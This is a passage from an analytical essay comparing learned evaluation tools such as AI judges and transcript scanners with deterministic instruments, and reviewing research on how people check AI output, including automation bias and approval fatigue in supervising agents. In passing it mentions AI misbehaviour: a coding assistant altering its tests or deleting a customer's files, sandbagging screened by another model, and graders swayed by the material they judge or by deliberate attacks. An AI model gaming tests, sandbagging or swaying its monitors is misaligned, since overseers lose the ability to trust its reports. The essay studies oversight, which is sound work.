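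Learned tools run inside ordinary software, so their users are exposed to failures like this one as well as the five kinds that follow.

### There is no specification to check the tool against

The presumption about computers grew out of a rule about simpler machines. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the classic wording, under which courts presume that "mechanical instruments were in order" at the relevant time. Being in order has a definite meaning for a weighing scale or for Horizon. Horizon was supposed to record each delivery of cash once, so if it recorded one delivery four times, it was out of order, regardless of how many people trusted it.

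An AI judge can be in working order and still give the wrong mark, so being in working order means much less for it than for a deterministic instrument. Suppose a judge gives a perfectly clear explanation two out of five for clarity, while the servers are running normally, the model's files are intact and every multiplication is correct. The judge's makers trained it on examples and never wrote down what mark any particular explanation should get. An evaluator can ask it to grade for clarity, but has to test how it responds to that request. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), notes that AI judges occasionally make up their own grading criteria.

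An experiment from August 2026 allows a direct comparison, because it used both kinds of grader on the same work. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, gave five language models office tasks that required calling a series of software tools, such as looking up a contract and then notifying its owner. A deterministic scorer marked each answer on four points:

- whether the model chose the right tools;
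- whether it supplied the right kinds of information to each tool, known as the arguments;
- whether it called the tools in the right order;
- whether it covered the whole request.

Six AI judges then marked the same answers on the same four points.

The scorer follows published formulas. For arguments, a call gets 1 if it has exactly the expected ones, 0.5 if it has those plus some extras, and 0 if any are missing. A human annotator who marked 120 of the hard cases agreed with the scorer 92.5% to 98.3% of the time on three of the points, but only 82.5% on arguments. The researchers could trace the disagreement to the formula's arguably mistaken penalty for extra arguments that the software permits and the annotator accepted. They were also able to recalculate the results under a more generous rule, which barely changed their ranking of the judges.

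An evaluator who finds a similar quirk in an AI judge has no formula to consult or correct. A user who can show that conventional software departs from its specification has found a bug, and can ask the supplier to fix it. But a wrong mark from a learned tool is usually one of the errors expected from its error rate. The supplier can retrain the model, but the new version may be wrong about other cases, so someone has to measure it again from the beginning.

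Some proposals for evidence law now distinguish tools along these lines. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project, suggested to the Ministry of Justice that courts apply different levels of scrutiny to regulated rule-based devices, semi-automated technologies and complex probabilistic systems. In the United States, a draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require AI-generated information to pass a reliability test when a party presents it without an expert witness. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* calls it the most prominent of a dozen proposals then out for comment. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, which leaves open what counts as simple. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules did not recommend the rule in May 2026. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) says it has revised the draft and will study it further.

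### Accuracy may not carry over to other cases

Any tool can fail on cases unlike those it was tested on. The Ariane 5 software failed this way, but an engineer could have found its limit by reading the code. Nobody can find a learned tool's limits by reading its parameters. Training leaves the tool with whatever patterns worked on the training data, including some that hold nowhere else.

*AgentJudgeBench* illustrates how far an AI judge's accuracy can fall. The researchers wrote each request in easy, medium and hard versions. The hard version was the vaguest, but all three had the same right answer. They scored each judge by how closely its marks matched those of the deterministic scorer, where 100% meant identical marks and about 50% meant marks unrelated to the scorer's. Without a reference answer, QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 95.6% as a judge of easy tasks done by a fairly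 strong model and 69.7% on hard tasks done by a weak one. An evaluator who tested the judge on the first set and used it on the second would overstate its accuracy by about 26 points. Accuracy fell as the tasks got harder for all 30 combinations of judge and tested model.

Special training for grading did not help. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to assess the quality of text, scored between 57% and 69% on these tasks, where a judge must decide whether a series of tool calls would work. The six general-purpose judges scored 20 to 30 points higher, though someone choosing a judge by its description might well have picked Prometheus 2.

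A learned tool can also leave out something that it would have reported if asked a different question. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each containing a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure, and gave them to four language models. When told to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mentioned the urgent finding in only 8% of cases, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 9%. Two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, mentioned it in 48% and 53%.

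Shin found a similar result with images. He added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. Both OpenAI models missed the star every time, although they usually reported it when asked to describe everything in the image. The experiment copies one in which 83% of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in a scan.

Under Shin's strictest wording, which asked about a nodule and told the models to mention nothing else, all four models left out every urgent finding, and they seem to have been only following instructions. That explanation is less convincing for the ordinary request, because few doctors who ask for a work-up of a nodule mean to exclude a collapsed lung. Shin replies to the objection about instructions that people in the original gorilla experiments missed the gorilla because they had been told to count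 something else. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because the descriptions came from templates, language models decided whether each answer mentioned the finding, and the gap ranged from minimal to complete across the seven models Shin tested in all.

A phrase search finds only the phrases on its list, and its user knows that. A transcript scanner that uses a language model may also report only what it was asked about, but it seems to read the whole transcript, so a lack of findings is easier to take as an all-clear. If an evaluator asks it whether a coding assistant altered its tests, it may not report that the assistant also deleted a customer's files.

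### Output varies with wording, repetition and time

Small changes in an AI judge's instructions can change its marks, whereas a deterministic instrument doesn't depend on careful phrasing. The technical lead of the university chatbot team noticed this in practice, and *AgentJudgeBench* measures the effect. When Verma and colleagues asked one judge for four separate marks in a fixed format, its agreement with the deterministic scorer was 4.8 to 6.5 points higher than when they let it answer freely. When a different judge marked a different model's work, the fixed format raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks but lowered it slightly on hard ones. Instructions that work well for one job may therefore work poorly for another.

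The standard instructions also made full marks the default when the judge had no reference answer. Changing the default to half marks raised average agreement by 5.6 points for the weakest tested model, whose wrong answers had been getting too much credit, but by no more than a point for the three strongest. An evaluator who compared a weak model with a strong one under the original wording would have underestimated the difference between them, even with no errors in the data or code.

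Repeating a test changes average results less than one might expect. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. Verma and colleagues varied it for two judges, and average agreement moved by at most 0.6 points. This is reassuring for someone who publishes averages over thousands of cases, but individual verdicts can change while the average stays the same. If a second run turned 50 passes out of 1,000 into fails and 50 fails into passes, the pass rate would be identical but 100 verdicts would be different. A financial auditor deciding whether to follow up a particular journal entry depends on a single verdict, so a stable average is little help.

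The judge can also change between uses. Most evaluators reach a commercial model through its supplier's servers, and the supplier can adjust or replace the model behind the same name without telling them. If an assistant scores 78% in January and its successor scores 83% in June, but the supplier changed the judge in April, that change may account for some or all of the improvement. Suppliers of conventional software issue updates too, but an auditor can usually keep the old version installed and run both on the same ledger to see what has changed.

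Outsiders cannot easily tell how often suppliers do this silently, because they would notice only if they kept re-marking old cases. Losing an old version causes practical problems even when nobody has hidden anything. One of the judges in *AgentJudgeBench* was a snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Microsoft's cloud service. When the researchers noticed a possible bias in it, they could not independently re-verify the finding because the snapshot was not reproducible. Their main results also hold for open models, which anyone can download and keep.

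### The material can sway the grader

A test script that expects 42 and receives 41 reports a failure, regardless of the comments in the code it is testing. A language model used as a grader receives its instructions and the material it grades as one body of text, so anything in that text can influence the result. Hostile input such as a malformed file can also crash a deterministic program or do worse, but it exploits a particular flaw, which a programmer can fix once they find it.

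Much of the influence on AI judges is unintentional. Silva and colleagues list several biases that researchers have found repeatedly, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a certain position. To counter the position bias, some evaluators have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order.

Giving an AI judge the correct answer can make its marking worse. When Verma and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer as a reference, agreement with the scorer fell by 3.9 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 1.5 for GPT-5.4, two of the strongest models, mainly because the judges marked down answers that did the same job in a different order. The researchers then gave Gemini a reference from an unrelated task. On hard tasks its agreement was 78.9%, the same as with the right reference, against 84.6% with none. A human marker would presumably have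 pointed out that the reference was for a different task. Verma and colleagues call this anchoring, but a judge that followed the reference ought to have done much worse with the wrong one. Perhaps having any reference made Gemini's marking stricter. QwQ-32B, by contrast, scored almost the same with the wrong reference as with none.

The stakes are higher when someone wants a particular verdict. Silva and colleagues include deliberate attacks among the known weaknesses of AI judges, and the author of audited material often has something to gain from a good result. An author can also mislead a judge unintentionally. The model's own mistaken reasoning misled the monitors that would have missed Anthropic's most serious incident. A judge's accuracy on ordinary material is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy when the author is dishonest or sincerely mistaken.

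### The tool may share errors with other checkers

A natural response to an unreliable judge is to add a second one. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same problems. Suppose that each judge misses 10% of problems. If their misses are independent, both miss a given problem with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the formula has a second term:

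P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

Here *p* is the share of problems that each judge misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. A single judge misses 100 out of 1,000 problems. If a second judge's misses were independent of the first's, both would miss 10 of the same problems, but with correlated misses, both miss 55.

The correlated judges also agree more often, so an evaluator who takes agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the pair that misses more problems. Independent judges would give the same verdict on 820 of the 1,000 problems, with both catching 810 and both missing 10. The correlated judges agree on 910, with both catching 855 and both missing 55.

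The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but *AgentJudgeBench* provides evidence that judges do share errors. It contains 321,648 paired evaluations, in which a judge marked the same answer once with the correct answer in view and once without. The six judges ranged from a small open model to some of the strongest commercial models of early 2026. Verma and colleagues report that on hard tasks all six scored between 77% and 82% without the correct answer in view, which is how evaluators usually have to work. The detailed results vary somewhat more, depending on which model's work the judges were marking. Scores were about 69% to 73% for the weakest tested model's work and 83% to 85% for that of one of the strongest. But on any one model's work, the six judges were within about four points of each other, so paying for a bigger judge made little difference to the score.

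The combined marks of a panel of all six judges reached 79.5%, slightly below the best single judge's 79.8%. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, many would have cancelled out, and the panel should have beaten its best member. The researchers conclude that the failures are correlated.

The pattern may have other causes. All the judges had the same instructions, with full marks as the default, and the researchers partly attribute the high agreement between judges without a reference to this. But changing the default made little difference for the stronger tested models, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Vague requests also contributed to the difficulty of the hard tasks, and any grader, including a human, will struggle when a request does not settle what the right answer is. The human annotator's 92.7% overall agreement with the scorer on hard cases suggests that the requests were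 not too vague to grade, though that figure measures something different from the judges' scores. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who added a second judge from this group would have gained almost nothing. If the cause is vagueness, replacing a judge with a person may not help much either.

An AI judge can share errors with the system it is grading as well as with other judges. If a coding assistant and its judge both learned from outdated manuals that a function is safe, the assistant will use it and the judge will approve. *Self-preference* is a separate problem in which a judge overrates its own work or work like its own. Silva and colleagues report that AI judges can favour models similar to themselves. Their survey also lists *preference leakage*, a bias that arises when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data for the system under test.

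Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. *AgentJudgeBench* addresses this by comparing the judge's marks with those of the deterministic scorer. GPT-5.4 was both a judge and one of the tested models, and it showed no unusual bias towards its own work on three of the four points. On the fourth, the order of the tool calls, the researchers measured a bias of 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 for the other models' work. This bias is large if real, but they found it only after the fact, and it was the finding they could not go back and check.

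Judges from the same family were not especially alike. When shown the reference, OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same mark 78.4% of the time, slightly below the average for all pairs. The most similar pair was GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, at 89.4%. Without the reference, chance-corrected agreement tended to be higher between judges of similar size. So using one Claude model to screen another for sandbagging, as Anthropic does, risks both self-preference and shared errors, but a judge from another company would not necessarily be independent.

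Adding a model to check the judge's work, which researchers call *meta-judging*, does not remove the problem. Silva and colleagues report that one such system was about 8% better than a single-model baseline and that another reduced position bias only modestly. They list shared model biases among the problems that remain. People who trained at the same firm can also share blind spots. Two conventional programs can share a flaw if they use the same faulty component, but an engineer can look for that component.

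### The case for learned tools

Despite these weaknesses, learned tools can find problems that no written rule describes. Anthropic reports images of child sexual abuse to the American clearing house for such material, and it finds most of them by *hash matching*. A program computes a fingerprint for each file and looks for it on a list of known files. The method is deterministic and easy to explain, but it cannot find a file that nobody has listed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports from hash matching and another 2,018, about one in seven of the combined total, from a learned classifier that can recognise unlisted material. These are reports rather than confirmed cases, and the counts do not show how much either tool missed.

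Written rules can also be too rigid. The formula in *AgentJudgeBench* penalised harmless extra arguments more strictly than the human annotator thought right, and a grader that considers meaning could in principle ignore them. After Anthropic found its misapplied flag, a language model went through the contractors' messages. A list of forbidden words would have been easier to check, but it would have missed any dangerous request that used none of the listed words.

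Conventional programs can also be opaque, so it is misleading to compare learned tools with an ideal program that everyone understands. Horizon followed written rules throughout, yet to a subpostmaster it was as opaque as any neural network. In the Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. In the fuller text from Westminster Brief, another peer recalled asking how anyone would feel if a court imprisoned them on evidence that they did not understand and nobody could explain. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* notes that the presumption also matters in payment disputes, where bank customers can face the same difficulty. The courts have had trouble with their own software too, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining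 access to justice in a digital age* cites revelations that the courts service had covered up a bug that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear so.

These programs were opaque because outsiders had no access to them or no time to read them. A user with no access to Horizon was in much the same position as a user with no access to an AI judge. But experts who got access to Horizon could identify its faults one by one, and courts could eventually act on their findings. Access to an AI judge would not reveal its faults in the same way.

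The table summarises how the two kinds of tool differ for the person relying on them.

| | Deterministic instrument | Learned tool | Consequence for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written rules define an error | No rule fixes the right output for each case | Has an error rate to go by, not a list of bugs |
| New cases | A programmer can often work out the limits from the code | Only trials reveal the limits | Cannot assume that tested accuracy will carry over |
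| Wording, repetition and time | Same input and version, same output | Output can vary, and the supplier may change the model unannounced | May mistake a change in the tool for a change in the system |
| Material under test | Can exploit specific flaws | Can influence the verdict through its content | Needs more caution when the author wants a good result |
| Shared errors | Often traceable to a common component | Hard to trace, even between models from different companies | Gains less from a second tool than its accuracy suggests |

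## Do people catch the tool's mistakes?

The usual safeguard against a learned tool's mistakes is to have a person check its output. When Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, a researcher read the responses that Sonnet 4.5 had scored as suspicious. Psychologists measure how well such checking works by giving people a tool that is sometimes wrong and counting the mistakes they let through. Much of this research comes from aviation and medicine. In a few recent experiments, participants did work closer to evaluation, rating or labelling text with an AI system's help. But they were paid online workers, not professionals searching transcripts for dangerous behaviour, so even these results may not apply to evaluators.

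### Following bad advice and missing what the tool didn't flag

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error in automation bias. Following wrong advice is an *error of commission*, as when an AI judge approves faulty code and the evaluator, who has the code on screen, approves it too. Missing a problem the tool did not flag is an *error of omission*, as when a transcript scanner fails to flag a bad run and the evaluator never opens the record. Checking the material on screen more carefully could prevent only the first kind of error.

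Much of the later work builds on Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time. They found that complacency sets in when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

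Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems largely by attention. People look less at a source of information that rarely fails. Suppose an evaluator needs two minutes to check each mark an AI judge gives. The evaluator will find a mistake every 20 minutes on average if one mark in ten is wrong, but only every 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, if one in 200 is wrong. Anyone with other work waiting will soon stop checking the more accurate judge, and on most days nothing bad will happen. But a run of 10,000 marks will still contain about 50 mistakes. And if the supplier replaces the judge with a worse one, an evaluator who has stopped checking has no way to notice.

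This also suggests why telling people to be vigilant does so little. It does not give them more time, and their own experience keeps leading them to think the checks waste time.

Many of the older experiments used automation without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the same bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but notes that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

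### People who rate and label text

The best evidence for evaluators comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers built an AI rater that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time.

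A company would most want a person's judgement on those 280 sentences, so Jain and colleagues tested how seeing the AI rater's output on them affected workers' accuracy. Each of ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, saw a different version of the output or none. When the AI rater was right, workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict judged 86% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When it was wrong, workers who saw all three did significantly worse than the unaided group, which judged 61.5% correctly. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

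The screen had shown these workers several warnings that the information could be misleading, which fits the older finding about instructions. Workers who saw only the search results and quoted evidence gained less when the AI rater was right (79.3%), but its mistakes did not make them less accurate.

Human judgement matters even more when it is the standard for validating an AI judge. Evaluators who need human labels for this may be tempted to save effort by having people correct the model's suggestions instead of labelling from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this practice with 410 online annotators. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York using 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label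 counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, and others first saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

Working alone, the annotators agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions first, they agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people made alone and 0.79 against the labels they made after seeing its suggestions.

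The usual signs of quality would have hidden this. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and failed the built-in comprehension questions no more often than the others. They also agreed with each other more: all five annotators accepted 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but 38% when the screen had highlighted the labels in advance. The suggestions didn't save any time, although the assisted groups had an extra question to answer.

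Annotators may sometimes have been right to follow a suggestion. People working alone often disagreed about these themes, and a suggestion could help them notice something they had overlooked. But a researcher could draw different conclusions from the conversations depending on which annotations served as the answer key. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19. Whichever number is closer to the truth, an answer key made with GPT-4's suggestions can't serve as an independent check on GPT-4.

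### Reviewing code

Code reviewers, like evaluators, have to find problems without knowing how many there are. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) analysed 72 reviews in which 29 developers looked for faults planted in short programs. Some reviews started from scratch, and others from a ChatGPT-written review that the developer could edit, cut or extend.

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from a blank page found a median of 50%. If the developers given ChatGPT's review had searched just as well for themselves and kept its correct findings, they should have reached about 71%, assuming that the two sets of misses were unrelated:

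1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 0.71

They also found a median of 50%. This comparison is rough, since it mixes an average with a median and the misses probably overlapped. Still, the developers found hardly any planted faults that ChatGPT had missed. They kept an average of 7.1 out of its 8.8 comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. In total, the reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those that started from nothing.

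In a third group, the initial review listed every planted fault, and the developers nearly always kept them all. So they could recognize a real fault when it was pointed out, but their search of the rest of the program suffered, which is the error of omission. The assisted reviews reported more problems in total, but independent developers rated the extra ones as less serious than the planted faults. Review time did not differ significantly between the groups.

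A current model would find more than 42% of such faults, and the developer's review would improve as a result, but the developer might still add very little to what the model found.

Knowing that AI was involved does not seem to make reviewers careless. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people reviewed four Python files, with some passages labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. The labels did not change how closely people scrutinised the code, but they did increase the time people spent on it. However, these reviewers were checking code that an AI tool had supposedly written, and had no AI-written list of faults to distract them from the rest of the code.

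### When the reviewer reads only what the tool flags

Omission matters most when a tool decides what people read, as in Anthropic's searches of its transcripts. Suppose a set of records contains 100 problems, and a reviewer who reads everything finds 80. The organisation buys a tool that flags 90 of the 100. The reviewer now reads only the flagged records and, being as good as before, confirms 80% of the real problems among them:

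0.90 × 0.80 × 100 = 72

The tool detects a larger share of problems than the reviewer, but together they find eight fewer than the reviewer did alone. The tool must now flag a problem and the reviewer must then confirm it, and some problems are missed at each step. To find more than before, the reviewer would have to confirm more than 80 of the 90 flagged problems, or about 89%.

The result of 72 depends on several assumptions, and changing them can reverse the conclusion.

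| What happens | Problems found |
|---|---|
| The reviewer reads everything without a tool | 80 |
| The reviewer reads only flagged records and confirms 80% of the real problems | 72 |
| Flags help the reviewer, who confirms 95% | 85 or 86 |
| The tool misses only problems that the reviewer would have missed anyway | 80 |
| The tool misses only problems that the reviewer would have found | 70 |
| The reviewer reads everything first, then sees the flags and accepts half of the real problems they add | 89 |
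| The reviewer has no tool and time to read only a tenth of the records | 8 |

The confirmation rate is probably the least realistic assumption. A flag shows the reviewer where to look, and the developers in the third code-review group kept nearly every real fault they were shown. But a reviewer who has just dismissed fifty false alarms may also dismiss the next real problem, and the example does not include false alarms.

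The last row is closest to the situation of Anthropic, which had 481 million transcripts and would have found almost nothing without a filter. The loss from 80 to 72 arises only when a reviewer could have read everything and now does not, as might happen in an audit of a small company's journals or a test with 200 transcripts.

An organisation can also have people judge the cases where the tool's confidence is low. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI rater's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and used the workers' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the workers could see the evidence. The method depends on the tool having low confidence when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI rater was wrong about roughly 125 of the high-confidence sentences, which no person would have checked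 under this arrangement.

### Whether expertise protects people

Online workers have little at stake and no professional training, so experts might do better. Most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine, where doctors, like financial auditors, are personally accountable for their conclusions.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category according to how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists put 79.7% of mammograms in the right category when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,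 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience therefore helped a good deal, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The comparison is between good and bad suggestions, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

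Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course. Each worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

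The same team then tried to reduce the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of the advice on each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit might be small or quite large.

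The traffic light came from the average rating of three other language models. It worked here because those models could often tell when the researchers had corrupted ChatGPT's advice. It is less certain that they would recognise ChatGPT's own mistakes, since the AI judges in *AgentJudgeBench* tended to fail on the same cases even when they came from different companies.

Doctors in real clinics don't always defer to AI tools. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that assists when patients move from primary care to a specialist. The researchers could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors with PreA from those of doctors without it, and they found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The notes should have differed if doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, so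 this is good evidence that these doctors did not copy it wholesale. But the analysis did not test what they did when the chatbot was wrong, and it could have missed a few bad decisions among many sound ones.

### Auditors who trust the tool too little

People can also reject advice they ought to take. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which highly experienced financial auditors assessed the discount rate that a company's management had used to value an asset. The discount rate converts future income into today's money, and a small change in it makes a large difference to the value. For example, £10 million due in ten years is worth about £4.6 million today at 8%, but about £5.6 million at 6%. Managers who want their company's assets to look valuable therefore have a reason to prefer the lower rate.

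In the experiments, management's rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist always told the auditors so. Peecher and colleagues varied how much the specialist had relied on AI but kept the specialist's qualifications and conclusion the same. Beforehand, they asked some auditors to write about their strongest professional skills and others to write about their weakest, which often included data analytics and IT.

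Auditors who had been thinking about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and they thought the specialist less competent. As a result, they were more willing to accept management's aggressive estimate. The effect disappeared among auditors who had written about their strongest skills. In a second experiment, such auditors gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group did.

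Peecher and colleagues conclude that apparent aversion to algorithms may be a way for people to protect their self-regard. This explains the difference between the groups well, because both received identical advice. But it doesn't show that auditors are generally wrong to be wary. The specialist in these experiments was always right, so distrust could only do harm, whereas a real specialist's AI tool would sometimes produce a bad number. The auditors were also judging a human expert who had used AI, rather than reading a score on a screen.

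These findings come from practising professionals in their own field, unlike the work with online raters. They also show that an auditor who ignores the tool may believe the client instead, whereas much advice about automation bias assumes that a person who relies less on the tool will rely more on the evidence.

### Why people rely too much or too little

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its research summary that false alarms are a frequent cause of disuse, where people ignore a tool instead of over-relying on it. In the earlier example, only one in six flagged journals was fraudulent. An auditor who investigates five legitimate entries for every fraudulent one may start to dismiss flags quickly, including correct ones. A tool that rarely raises false alarms but misses many problems encourages over-reliance, because its user sees only its successes.

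People also defer more to a tool when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An evaluator can easily check a scanner that points to the exact command an assistant used to delete a file. But if an AI judge gives a 30-hour run six out of ten for honesty, the evaluator would have to read the run and grade it again to check the score. Evaluators are therefore most likely to over-rely on these tools for long, complicated material, which is where they most want help.

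Experiments with auditors and annotators suggest that self-confidence, workload and screen design also affect how much people rely on the tool. But an organisation can't simply set reliance at the right level, because people can rely on a tool too much and too little at the same time, as Jain's online workers did. When they saw the AI rater's full output, they accepted some of its mistakes, but they also got wrong 14% of the sentences that it got right.

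Suppose a tool produces 1,000 verdicts, 900 right and 100 wrong. A reviewer who can't tell them apart and accepts 95% of both catches five mistakes and rejects 45 good verdicts. If a general warning lowers the acceptance rate to 80%, the reviewer catches 20 mistakes but rejects 180 good verdicts, and total errors rise from 140 to 260. General warnings can only trade missed mistakes for rejected good verdicts. Reviewers benefit from anything that lets them tell good verdicts from bad ones, such as evidence they can check or a warning about a particular case.

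Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* also suggests it, with developers seeing the automated review only after they have submitted their own. This loses most of the time the tool might have saved, which may be why few people would choose it.

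### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In most of these experiments, people checked a single verdict. But an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may ask its user to approve one action after another. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent this way damages the abilities that supervision requires.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent is hard because users must judge whether each step is safe while trying to get something done, and the agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. As they become passive, they lose track of what the agent is doing and get less practice at doing the work themselves. The paper connects this to what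 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

People's approvals may also create a feedback loop, because developers may use them to train the next version of the agent. If tired people approve whatever plans are confidently worded and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such plans, making careful review less likely.

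The claim that people supervise agents inattentively is the best supported, because Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts it for someone who has other work and an agent that is usually right. The direct evidence on approval fatigue is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a post by Anthropic about a feature of its own coding tool, an anonymous online guide, a working paper on traps for AI agents, and a 2013 study of boredom in people supervising several unmanned vehicles. High approval rates would not prove inattention either, because an attentive user may also approve most requests. If 198 of an agent's 200 requests are reasonable, an attentive user approves only two fewer than an inattentive user who approves them all.

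There is less evidence for the stronger claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at it over time. Much of the cited research is about people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay. They are not overseeing the model the way an evaluator oversees an agent, so whether they lose skill is a separate question. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on users' reports that the work is dull and that their attention drifts. They cite no study that follows people who supervise agents and measures whether their detection rate falls.

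One result from Google DeepMind suggests the opposite. Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of online workers in several waves, and unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first to 82.7% in the last. Judging AI output for some weeks or months appears to have made the workers better at it. The result does not refute Mitchell and colleagues, because some of the weaker raters may have dropped out, and researching a sentence oneself is more active than clicking to approve a command. But it does suggest that the kind of oversight matters, and that work that requires a real judgement each time can build skill.

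Practised raters who saw the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence still did significantly worse than practised raters without help. They had kept their ability but did not use all of it when they could see the AI rater's answer.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This is a good reason to think that adaptation will be harder, but it isn't evidence that it fails. They partly agree with those who say that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that a tired person won't read those carefully either.

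They recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, grouping an agent's related actions for review together, and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. These would help with ordinary inattention, even if it leaves no lasting damage. They also suggest watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, though they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers might speed up because of fatigue or practice, and the organisation could tell which only by measuring how many mistakes they miss, for instance by planting some.

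## Do evaluators lose the ability to test without the tool?

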